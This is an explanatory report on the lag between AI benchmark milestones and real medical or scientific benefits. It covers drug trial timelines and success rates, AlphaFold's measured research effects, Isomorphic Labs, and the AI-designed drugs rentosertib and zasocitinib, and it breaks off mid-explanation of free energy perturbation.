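# From AI test scores to cures and new physics: how long it takes and what stands between

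## The stages between a test score and a benefit

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. The tasks might be answering biology exam questions or predicting the shapes of proteins. Over the past decade, AI systems have reached high scores on many benchmarks in medicine and science, and their developers have expected new drugs, earlier diagnoses and discoveries in physics to follow. Some of these benefits arrived within a few years, but others have not arrived yet.

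The starting point for measuring how soon AI progress reaches patients or physicists is a capability milestone, a stated level of performance that an AI system reaches on a benchmark or a real research task. The lag is the time from that milestone to a later stage, such as the first use in a hospital or the first measured benefit. A lag means little unless both ends are clear. Writers on drug development, for example, quote figures of eight, 28 and 36 years that seem to measure the same thing. Eight years is the time from the first human trial to approval, 28 years is the time from the beginnings of research on the biology to the first human trial, and 36 years covers both periods.

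### From score to outcome in six stages

In an invented example, an overactive enzyme slowly destroys the kidneys of people with an inherited disease, and no drug blocks it. The enzyme is a possible drug target (the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on).

The first stage is a *score*. An AI system that predicts how small molecules attach to proteins gets the top result on a benchmark of known cases. The second stage is *useful work on a real research task*. Chemists looking for a kidney drug use the system to pick 200 molecules out of several million, make those 200, and find more that stick to the target enzyme than their old method usually found. The third stage is a *discovery*, which happens if the chemists learn something nobody knew before, such as that one of the molecules blocks the enzyme in living kidney cells.

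*Validation* means checking that a result holds outside the test, by experiment, clinical trial or proof. Validating the kidney drug takes animal studies and then years of trials in people. The drug may block the enzyme perfectly and still not prevent kidney failure, because something else may be driving the damage by the time patients fall ill. If the trials succeed, a regulator gives *permission to use* the drug.

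*Adoption wide enough to change outcomes* requires doctors to test for the disease, somebody to pay, and patients to keep taking the pills. In England and Wales, a new drug must also be judged cost-effective before the National Health Service will use it, according to *Patent to patient*, a study of access to cancer drugs. Availability also differs by country. Of the 79 new active substances that companies launched worldwide in 2025, 30 were launched only in China, according to *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a firm that runs clinical trials for drug makers.

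Other fields skip some of these stages. A result in theoretical physics needs a proof or an experiment but no regulator's approval, and it is adopted when other physicists build on it. Software for reading breast X-rays involves no new discovery, so it goes straight from useful work to validation. A chatbot can reach millions of people before anyone has validated it.

### Why a high score may not carry over

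Predictive validity is how strongly a score at one stage correlates with success at a later stage. It can be low even when the benchmark looks close to the real job. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives an example. AI systems were improving steadily on PoseBusters, a benchmark in which they predict how a small molecule is positioned against a protein. But on a 2024 test with new laboratory data from the company Leash Bio, they did little better than chance at predicting which small molecules bind. Newer systems may do better, but PoseBusters uses pairs already known to bind, so it doesn't test the chemist's task of finding out which ones do.

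Benchmark makers favour tasks like PoseBusters because the answers are already known and a computer can mark them. David Shaywitz, in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), argues that AI does best where there are enough relevant observations, a well-specified goal, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback. Finding a molecule that sticks to a protein nearly meets those conditions, but finding out whether it helps a patient does not, because that takes years and costs millions. Shaywitz suggests that much AI work on drugs focuses on problems because they are easier to study.

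A score can also overstate a system's ability if the questions were in its training data. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which can include published test questions and their answers. Developers may also tune their systems to the tests that customers look at. Epoch AI accepts that such overfitting distorts comparisons between models at a given moment, but worries less about it over several years, because older benchmarks had the same flaw and solving them still went together with real gains in ability. That is a fair defence of the long-term trend, but it doesn't help in judging how well a particular score will hold up on new problems.

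An exam question also usually supplies the context a candidate needs. In a laboratory, someone has to work out which facts matter, and some of them have not been written down. Shaywitz points out that researchers may learn little about a patient from what a compound does in one cell type at one concentration, and that the same experiment can give a different result in another laboratory because of a detail that seemed incidental. A model can't learn such a detail if nobody recorded it.

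Finally, most benchmarks involve no physical work. A system could correctly answer every question in ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, without anyone running an experiment. Later, a clinical trial requires finding patients, giving them the drug and waiting. Enrolling the patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). A stage like this is a bottleneck because it limits the speed of the whole process even when other stages become faster.

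### How a drug gets from target to pharmacy

Drug developers start with a hypothesis that acting on a particular target will change the course of a disease. They screen large numbers of molecules for ones that act on it, then alter the best candidates to make them more potent, more selective and easier for the body to absorb. Next, they test the candidates in cells and animals for signs of benefit and poisoning.

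Animal results are a weak guide in some fields. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, found that 20% led to human trials. The reviewers could trace what later happened to 83 drugs. Regulators had approved three of these as new drugs for the use tested in rodents. Another 29 had approval for a different use.

Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, often in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the drug to patients to look for early signs that it works and to find the right dose. Phase 3 tests for benefit in a large group, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment. Each trial has an endpoint, the outcome it measures to decide whether the treatment works. For the invented kidney drug, the natural endpoint would be kidney failure, which may take many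 years to appear. The developers might therefore use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement, such as protein in the urine, that stands in for the slower outcome. After phase 3, the company sends its results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

For usual durations and success rates at each step, the most complete public set comes from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, who combined FDA records with commercial databases for 2000–2018. The table sets their figures beside success rates for 2014–2023 from the data firm Citeline, which its parent company published as Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

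| Step | Months until the next step begins | Patients per trial | Share moving on, 2000–2018 | Share moving on, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | – | 68% | – |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16 (to approval) | – | 88% | 92% |

Multiplying the success rates of the phases shows that 12.5% of drugs entering phase 1 reach approval at the older rates, and 6.7% at the newer ones. (The section on estimating dates covers the formulas.) Phase 2 has the lowest success rate in both columns because it is the first test of the hypothesis about the disease in patients.

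### How long the trials take

The months in the table add up to about seven years from the first human trial to approval, but other sources give longer times. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022), the source of the eight years in Epoch AI's report, gives a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. After adjusting for regulatory factors, the paper puts the typical drug at 9.1 years. Applied Clinical Trials reports 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, and IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for 2025.

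The estimates differ partly because they treat the time between trial phases differently. Sertkaya and colleagues let each phase begin before the last has finished, whereas IQVIA found idle time between trials, which grew by three months in 2025. The samples also differ, so the gap between 8.3 and 10 years doesn't reliably measure a slowdown. For a drug entering trials now, eight to ten years is a reasonable base rate, meaning the time similar drugs have taken in the past.

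The time from first trial to approval varies widely. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, took 984 days, while some drugs in the Brown sample took more than twenty years. Osimertinib received accelerated approval, which lets the FDA accept a surrogate endpoint while the company gathers firmer evidence. Accelerated approval was associated with trial times about three years shorter. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, took only 1,043 days without accelerated approval, but its maker had already taken three other drugs for the disease through trials and approval.

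### How many drugs survive

The usual rule of thumb is that one in ten drugs entering phase 1 reaches the market. Chancellor (2024), in a Citeline white paper, traces it to a 2014 article that found 10.4%. Later updates of the same series gave 7.9% and then 6.7%. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, found 14.3%, more than double the latest Citeline figure.

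Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. The 6.7% is based on 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease, according to In Vivo's article of the same title. If a company tries a drug in four cancers and gets it approved for one, that counts as one success and three failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted active ingredients, so the same drug counts as one success. They also looked at only 18 large companies, and their 14.3% is the average of the companies' rates. Dividing the total of 274 approvals by all 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%.

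Success rates depend more on the kind of drug than on the choice of average. Using trial records of 21,143 compounds, Wong, Siah and Lo's *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports success rates of 13.8% overall, 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious disease. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* repeats these figures.

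Epoch AI uses a simpler figure, a failure rate of about 50% in each of three phases, citing *Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2022). At that rate, 12.5% of drugs would pass all three phases, which is close to the more generous estimates. But the even split is misleading, because about a third of drugs or fewer pass phase 2, rather than half.

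Sun and colleagues attribute 40–50% of drug failures to lack of effect, 30% to toxicity, 10–15% to poor drug-like properties such as absorption, and about 10% to commercial or planning reasons. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) gathered studies going back to the 1960s and found that 80–91% of drugs entering trials failed throughout that period, and that biology accounted for 77% of the failures. Several of these researchers work for groups opposed to animal testing, and they argue that the record supports replacing it. A critic objected that persistent failure does not show that animal tests are the cause, and they replied in *Six decades of evidence*. The objection is a good one, but it does not cast doubt on the failure rate itself.

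Early evidence suggests that AI improves one row of the table, the success rate in phase 1. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase 1 in the latest three-year window, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In phase 2, the AI-enabled programmes did no better than the others. Most of them used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. Santoro (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that found the same pattern, with success rates of 80–90% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2. Both samples are small, but the pattern is what we would expect if AI had improved the molecules but not the choice of targets. Shaywitz and co-authors modelled equal improvements at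 different steps of drug development and found that raising success rates around phase 2 would do the most good.

### The 28 years before the first trial

The longest of Epoch AI's figures is a median of 28 years from the start of research on a novel target to its first clinical trial. It comes from *Timelines of translational science* (McNamee, Walsh and Ledley, 2017), which gives 28 years in its summary and 29 in its results. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2010–2014, McNamee and colleagues counted the scientific publications about each drug's target year by year. For 102 drugs, the running total followed an S-shaped curve. They measured from the point where the curve, plotted on a logarithmic scale, bends upward most sharply (where its second derivative is largest). Approval came a median of 36 years after that point.

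Nobody was developing a medicine for most of that time. For ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, the count starts in 1976 with early studies of how the disease runs in families, before anyone had identified the protein the drug acts on. Studies that count from a recognised key discovery find shorter times to market. McNamee and colleagues cite one with an average of 25 years and another with a median of 22. Not all the targets were new, since 49 of the 102 drugs followed an earlier drug of the same kind. The sample includes only approved drugs, so it omits targets that never led to one.

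How much of the 28 years remains after an AI milestone depends on the target the milestone helps with. If biologists already understand the target well, most of that time has passed. Trials for such targets also went faster, taking 8.5 years on average when they began after the growth in publications had slowed, compared with 11.5 years when they began earlier. Work on a new target has no such head start, and a better tool for designing molecules speeds up only part of it.

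### Treatment, cure and fewer deaths

A treatment improves the course of a disease or relieves its symptoms. A cure removes the disease, so the patient needs no further treatment. Ivacaftor is a treatment that patients have to keep taking. Sofosbuvir, another drug in the McNamee sample, cures most hepatitis C patients by clearing the virus within months when they take it with other antivirals. People still die of hepatitis C because many carriers do not know they have it or cannot get the drug.

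How much a drug reduces deaths across a population depends as much on how many patients take it as on how well it works. Suppose 10,000 people a year die of the invented kidney disease, and the new drug prevents one in five deaths among those who take it. If doctors diagnose half the patients in time, and half of those get the drug and stay on it, deaths fall by 500, or 5%. A weaker drug could save more lives if everyone took it, and so can a vaccine, which prevents a disease rather than curing it.

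Adoption times are less well documented than trial times. A common estimate is that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of such estimates, traces the number to a calculation from 2000 that added the lags from several studies. The 17 years run from the original research to use in practice, so adding the eight or ten years a drug spends in trials would count some years twice.

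## AlphaFold: protein structures and the drugs expected from them

AlphaFold is an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In November 2020, its second version, AlphaFold2, came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments, and many observers expected new medicines to follow. AlphaFold has since changed how biologists study proteins, but an effect on drug development is much harder to find.

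### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein does in the cell and which drugs can attach to it. The order of the amino acids is encoded in DNA, so it is cheap to find, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences.

The shape is much harder to find. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and infer its shape from the pattern the rays make. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), an economic study of AlphaFold2's effects. Since the 1970s, researchers have published about 130,000 distinct structures, which cover less than 0.1% of known proteins.

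Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, without an experiment. Trying every shape would take too long. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. Even at 10^13 per second, testing them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

Since 1994, researchers have compared prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction). The organisers choose proteins whose structures experimenters have found but not yet released. Teams predict the structures from the proteins' sequences, and the organisers compare the predictions with the real structures.

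The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can. It then calculates what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions and averages the four percentages. Percentages of 40, 60, 80 and 100, for example, would give a score of 70. CASP's assessors had long treated a prediction that scored 90 as equal to a structure determined by experiment.

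Until 2016, the winning team's average score rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. John Moult, who founded CASP, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped assess the results, predicted that the advance would change medicine.

DeepMind published AlphaFold2's code in July 2021, together with about 365,000 predicted protein structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

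### Why the problem suited AI

AlphaFold2's developers could train it on a large, clean archive, the Protein Data Bank, which has collected experimental structures since the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish them. Each entry gives the positions of the protein's atoms in a standard form, along with measures of quality.

Sequence databases also helped. AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms and looks for statistical patterns in how they vary. These patterns indicate which amino acids are likely to sit close together once the chain has folded, so AlphaFold2 can often predict a protein's shape even when nobody has determined the structure of a similar protein.

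The task also had a well-defined output (a set of coordinates) and an established way to check it. A computer can score a prediction once the true structure is available, and CASP used unreleased structures, so no system could have memorised the answers.

Medicine has no archive of similar size and quality that records what happens to patients when a drug blocks a given protein.

### Experiments continued

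Hill and Stein found no decline in new experimental protein structures after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021, which suggests that it could not replace laboratory work. They counted 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and COVID-19 proteins. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

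Overall, experimenters did not shift towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts poorly, though Hill and Stein cite work by Jerry Qian that found such a shift within narrow classes of proteins.

One possible reason for the lack of change is that structural biologists prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. The predictions also have limitations that matter to drug developers. When Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, they found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, whereas a chemist often needs to know the shape it takes with a particular molecule attached.

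AlphaFold's predictions made some experiments easier. Most crystallographers interpret their X-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before 2021, researchers working on an unusual protein often had no suitable starting structure. For proteins with no measurable similarity to any solved protein, researchers used molecular replacement for just under 50% of crystal structures before AlphaFold2's release. That share rose by 21 percentage points afterward.

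Many researchers also reported which starting structure they had used. By early 2024, more than half of those working on proteins without a close relative whose structure had been solved said they had used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with 10% of those working on proteins with such a relative.

### Research on proteins without a known structure

Hill and Stein also measured whether the predictions affected other research on proteins. They used a database of about 570,000 proteins that expert curators had selected for their biological importance and linked to the main papers about each. Only 8% of these proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021. The predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest.

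Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in research funding, cancels out. The method assumes that research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2. That is plausible because the two had followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020.

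However, proteins with a structure started with far more papers, averaging 4.8 each in those four years compared with 0.55 for proteins without one. Hill and Stein therefore compared percentage changes instead of numbers of papers. The table shows their regression results converted to percentage changes from 2017–2021 to 2022–2024. The paper counts exclude reports of new structures.

| Measure | Change for proteins with a structure | Change for proteins without one | Relative difference | 95% confidence interval |
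|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, counted in full for every protein they cover | −39% | −29% | +16% | +14% to +19% |
| Papers, divided among the proteins they cover | −39% | −26% | +22% | +19% to +26% |
| Papers about a single protein | −38% | −23% | +25% | +21% to +30% |
| Early drug experiments | −44% | −43% | +2% | −22% to +34% |

The counts fell in both groups, probably because curators had not yet added many recent papers. In the first row, research on proteins without a structure fell to 71% of its earlier rate, compared with 61% for the others. The 16% relative increase comes from dividing 0.71 by 0.61, which gives 1.16. Depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers, basic research on proteins without a structure rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the others. By 2024, the difference had grown to 35 to 40%.

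AlphaFold2 is a likely cause, because by 2024 papers about proteins without an earlier structure cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about the other proteins did. The size of the effect is less certain because it depends on which proteins count as already solved. When Hill and Stein also counted proteins with a moderately similar solved relative as solved, the increase fell to between 7% and 17%.

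AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her team find out how zebrafish eggs recognise sperm. They already knew that fertilisation required a protein called Bouncer on the egg's surface. AlphaFold's predicted structure of another protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that three sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer. They still had to test this in the laboratory, and they published the confirming experiments in 2024.

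### No clear change in early drug experiments

Drug developers can use a protein's known structure to screen by computer for molecules likely to fit the protein, and to see which parts of a promising molecule to change so that it fits better. If the new structures were leading to new drugs, an early sign would be chemists testing molecules against proteins whose structures were previously unknown.

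Hill and Stein looked for this in ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how molecules act on proteins. They found a relative increase of 2%, which they could not distinguish from zero. The estimate is so imprecise (see the last row of the table) that they could have missed an increase as large as the one in basic research.

The data are also incomplete, because drug companies do many of these experiments and often don't publish them. The figures cover only about three years after the release, and ChEMBL dates most experiments by when the results appeared in print, so some recent work would be missing. The comparison was designed to detect a shift towards proteins without known structures, so it would miss any help AlphaFold2 gave chemists in making better drugs against proteins whose structures were already known.

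Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of most useful drug targets, which would be one explanation if drug research really did not shift. They cite a US government research programme's estimate that up to 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, of which approved drugs act on only about 15%. That suggests many unused targets remain, although it does not show how many of them lacked a solved structure.

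Hill and Stein think a structure alone is probably not enough to start a drug project. Developers first need evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease. The HIV drug saquinavir shows how quickly a structure can lead to a drug once that evidence exists. Researchers showed that the virus needs an enzyme called protease to multiply, and others then solved the enzyme's structure in 1989. Chemists used its shape to design molecules to block it, and the FDA approved saquinavir in 1995. Even with that evidence, six years was unusually short, because regulators had sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic.

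Many of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 predicted have no such history of research. Papers linking these proteins to disease were among those that increased most by 2024, so biologists may now be catching up. Hill and Stein call their explanation speculative, but it fits the fact that decades of research usually come before the first trial of a drug against a new target.

### More links to clinical articles and patents

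A study from the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy, reports more positive results. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared research that cited the main AlphaFold2 papers, directly or through other papers, with other work in structural biology.

Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers with a link to AlphaFold2, and this increase was double that for other AI methods of predicting protein structures. Patents were 23 to 34% more likely to cite research that built on AlphaFold2, or the researchers who did that work. The increase for patents was similar to that for other major advances in structural biology, so it may reflect how useful new methods spread in general.

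The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Hill and Stein followed proteins, while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson followed papers and researchers. Suppose a team uses AlphaFold2 to study a well-known cancer protein, and a clinical article and a patent then cite the team's paper. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson would count both citations, but Hill and Stein would see no shift towards proteins without a structure.

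Researchers also chose whether to use AlphaFold2, and those who did may already have been more productive or closer to medical research. Hill and Stein cite work by Zhengyi Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson adjusted for differences between groups, but some of their results suggest that these differences still matter. For example, they found that papers linked to AlphaFold2 gained citations in clinical articles, but they found no increase when they compared researchers instead of papers.

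Hill and Stein's study is better evidence on whether AlphaFold2 is leading to new drug targets, because DeepMind released predictions for almost all the proteins in their database within a few months, so the results depend less on which laboratories chose to use them. The Innovation Growth Lab study is better evidence of how widely AlphaFold2 has spread, since it found direct or indirect links to about 550,000 publications. However, a citation in a clinical article is weak evidence of progress toward a treatment, because researchers cite papers for many reasons, including background.

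### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021, within Alphabet, Google's parent company, to design drugs with AI. The company builds on AlphaFold, but drug designers also need to know how a molecule and a protein fit together. In 2024, Isomorphic and Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with small molecules, DNA and RNA.

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a newer system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult benchmark. On the structures least like those in its training data, IsoDDE correctly predicted the position of a small molecule about half the time, compared with about a quarter for AlphaFold 3, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). IsoDDE also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which the PoseBusters benchmark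 does not test.

Isomorphic Labs announced a $600 million funding round in March 2025 and raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026. A $5 billion round on 17 November 2026 brought the total to $7.7 billion. Jensen (2026) reported in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in the biotechnology industry that year.

Large drug companies have also partnered with Isomorphic. In 2024, Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, with further payments if the research succeeds. Novartis expanded its agreement in February 2025, and Johnson & Johnson signed one in January 2026. Merck joined on 19 November 2026 with a project on a single cancer target. Isomorphic will supply the molecular designs, and Merck will run the animal studies and clinical trials, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic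 Research Collaboration* (2026).

Isomorphic Labs has not announced giving any of its molecules to a person. In its funding statement of 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results (from before human trials) in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in work with partners. Hassabis said the money would help drive the first programmes "towards clinical trials". In the statement, the company did not name the first drug or give a date for the first trial.

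Isomorphic Labs' human trials are behind schedule. The company originally planned to start them by the end of 2025 and now aims for the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). In April 2026, its president, Max Jaderberg, said that it was "gearing up to go into the clinic", which WIRED's *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials* noted was later than planned.

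Isomorphic also plans to work with partners on understanding how diseases arise. Hill and Stein think a lack of this kind of knowledge is limiting the use of AlphaFold2's structures. Some other companies already have computer-designed drugs in late-stage trials. If Isomorphic's first trial begins in early 2027 and the drug succeeds in the usual eight to ten years, it would be approved between 2035 and 2037, at least 14 years after AlphaFold2's result at CASP.

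## Rentosertib and zasocitinib: computer-designed drugs in late trials

While Isomorphic Labs prepares for its first human trial, two drugs that other companies designed by computer have reached phase 3. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, which treats a deadly lung disease, and to design the molecule. Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, acts on a target that drug companies already knew. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, has applied for US approval. By December 2026, no regulator had approved either drug, or any other drug whose target or molecule was chosen mainly by AI.

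### An AI-chosen target for lung fibrosis

In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing harder and harder. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico looked for a new target. Its software, PandaOmics, started from molecular data on patients' lung tissue, such as which genes were unusually active. Several algorithms then scored genes by how closely they seemed linked to the disease. Some used the tissue data, while others used maps of how proteins interact, or the text of papers, grant applications and trial records.

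The researchers themselves narrowed the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for targets that were new to the disease and that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

TNIK was new as a target for lung fibrosis, but cancer researchers had studied it for years, and other researchers had published its structure with two inhibitors attached. Insilico therefore skipped much of the basic research that usually comes before the first trial of a drug against a new target.

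To check the method, Ren and colleagues trained their models on data from before a cutoff date and tested whether the models could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. This shows that the models can predict the industry's interests, but not that they can pick targets that work in patients, since most targets the industry takes up also fail.

A second program, Chemistry42, proposed molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the molecule that fuels it. The team required each one to form a bond with a particular amino acid and to reach into a deeper cavity, which helps a drug avoid other kinases. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound TNIK tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of changes produced rentosertib.

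All this took about 18 months from the start of the target search. Insilico says early drug discovery typically takes the industry 2.5 to 4 years. The dates below come from company announcements, trial reports and the plan Insilico gave journalists in July 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
| February 2021 | Insilico names the molecule it will take towards human trials |
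| November 2021 | First human doses, in a trial of very small amounts |
| June 2023 to August 2024 | Phase 2a trial in China |
| June 2025 | Phase 2a results appear in *Nature Medicine* |
| July 2026 | Insilico announces the start of phase 3 |
| December 2029 | First phase 3 results (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) |

Insilico Medicine's *AI-discovered Novel Antifibrotic Drug Goes First-in-Human* (2021) gives the dates of the candidate and the first doses, which went to eight healthy volunteers in Australia. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people and a separate one in China followed, and neither found a safety problem serious enough to stop the drug's development.

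If the plan holds, rentosertib will take almost nine years from first human dose to approval, within the usual eight to ten. Insilico Medicine's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, but once trials begin "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

### What 71 patients could show

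The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, 17 of them took a placebo and three groups of 18 took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what. The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath.

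Insilico's researchers report in *AI Meets IPF* that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval: 10.9 to 185.9 mL). It fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (95% confidence interval: a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL).

The two averages differ by 118.7 mL, but that difference is less certain than either average. The margins of error are about 87.5 mL and 95.9 mL. For two separate groups, the margin on the difference is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares:

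√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

On this rough calculation, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 11 mL to a gain of about 249 mL. The result leans towards a benefit but doesn't rule out no effect. The 60 mg group was also one of three, which made it more likely that at least one would show a good result by chance.

Individual measurements varied widely too. In two patients, lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment, about six times the average gain in the 60 mg group. The researchers also ran an analysis without these two patients. About half of all patients were taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. The trend was similar with and without these drugs, but the subgroups were tiny.

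The safety results were mixed. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that 70.6% of the placebo group had an adverse event, compared with 72.2% to 83.3% in the rentosertib groups. Serious events affected three patients on placebo, two on 30 mg once a day, four on 30 mg twice a day and seven on 60 mg. The 60 mg dose, which had the best lung result, also had the highest rate of serious events, at 39% of patients compared with 18% on placebo. The groups were small enough that this difference could be chance, but *AI Meets IPF* doesn't mention it and reports only a low rate of serious events in every group. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

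A trial like this can reveal common side effects and help a company decide whether to pay for a bigger one. Twelve weeks is too short to tell whether a gain in lung capacity lasts, and lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint for survival. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

### Straight to phase 3

Companies often run a larger phase 2b trial at this point to confirm the effect and settle the dose. Insilico decided to skip that step in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This saves time, but phase 3 will be the first sizeable test of whether the drug works.

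Insilico Medicine (2026) expects to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres, all in China, and to treat them for 52 weeks with either rentosertib once a day or a placebo. The primary endpoint is the yearly rate of decline in lung capacity. Insilico will also record how long patients go before the disease gets measurably worse.

The phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the same disease, had 1,177 patients, according to MIMS's *Nerandomilast may slow lung function decline in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025). A smaller trial can detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one. Insilico's researchers argue that their Chinese patients resemble those in a long-running British study. In 2025 they had a similar phase 2a trial under way in the United States, which should help test that claim.

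### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

In psoriasis, the immune system makes skin cells multiply too quickly, leaving raised, itchy patches. The enzyme TYK2 passes on some of the immune signals involved. Zasocitinib's designers didn't need AI to find TYK2 as a target, because genetic studies had already linked it to immune disease. Bristol Myers Squibb launched another TYK2 drug for psoriasis, Sotyktu, in 2022.

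The software company Schrödinger and Nimbus Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in Boston, worked together to find a molecule that would block TYK2 without blocking its close relatives JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, which do many other jobs in the body. The part that does the chemical work looks almost the same in all four enzymes, according to Schrödinger's magazine Extrapolations. Zasocitinib attaches to a different part of TYK2.

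Their main tool was free energy perturbation, a calculation that predicts which of two similar molecules will bind more tightly. A computer simulates the movements of the atoms while gradually turning molecule A into molecule B. It does this once with the molecule inside the protein and once with it in water. Each simulation gives a change in free energy, ΔG, and the difference between them is the predicted difference in binding:

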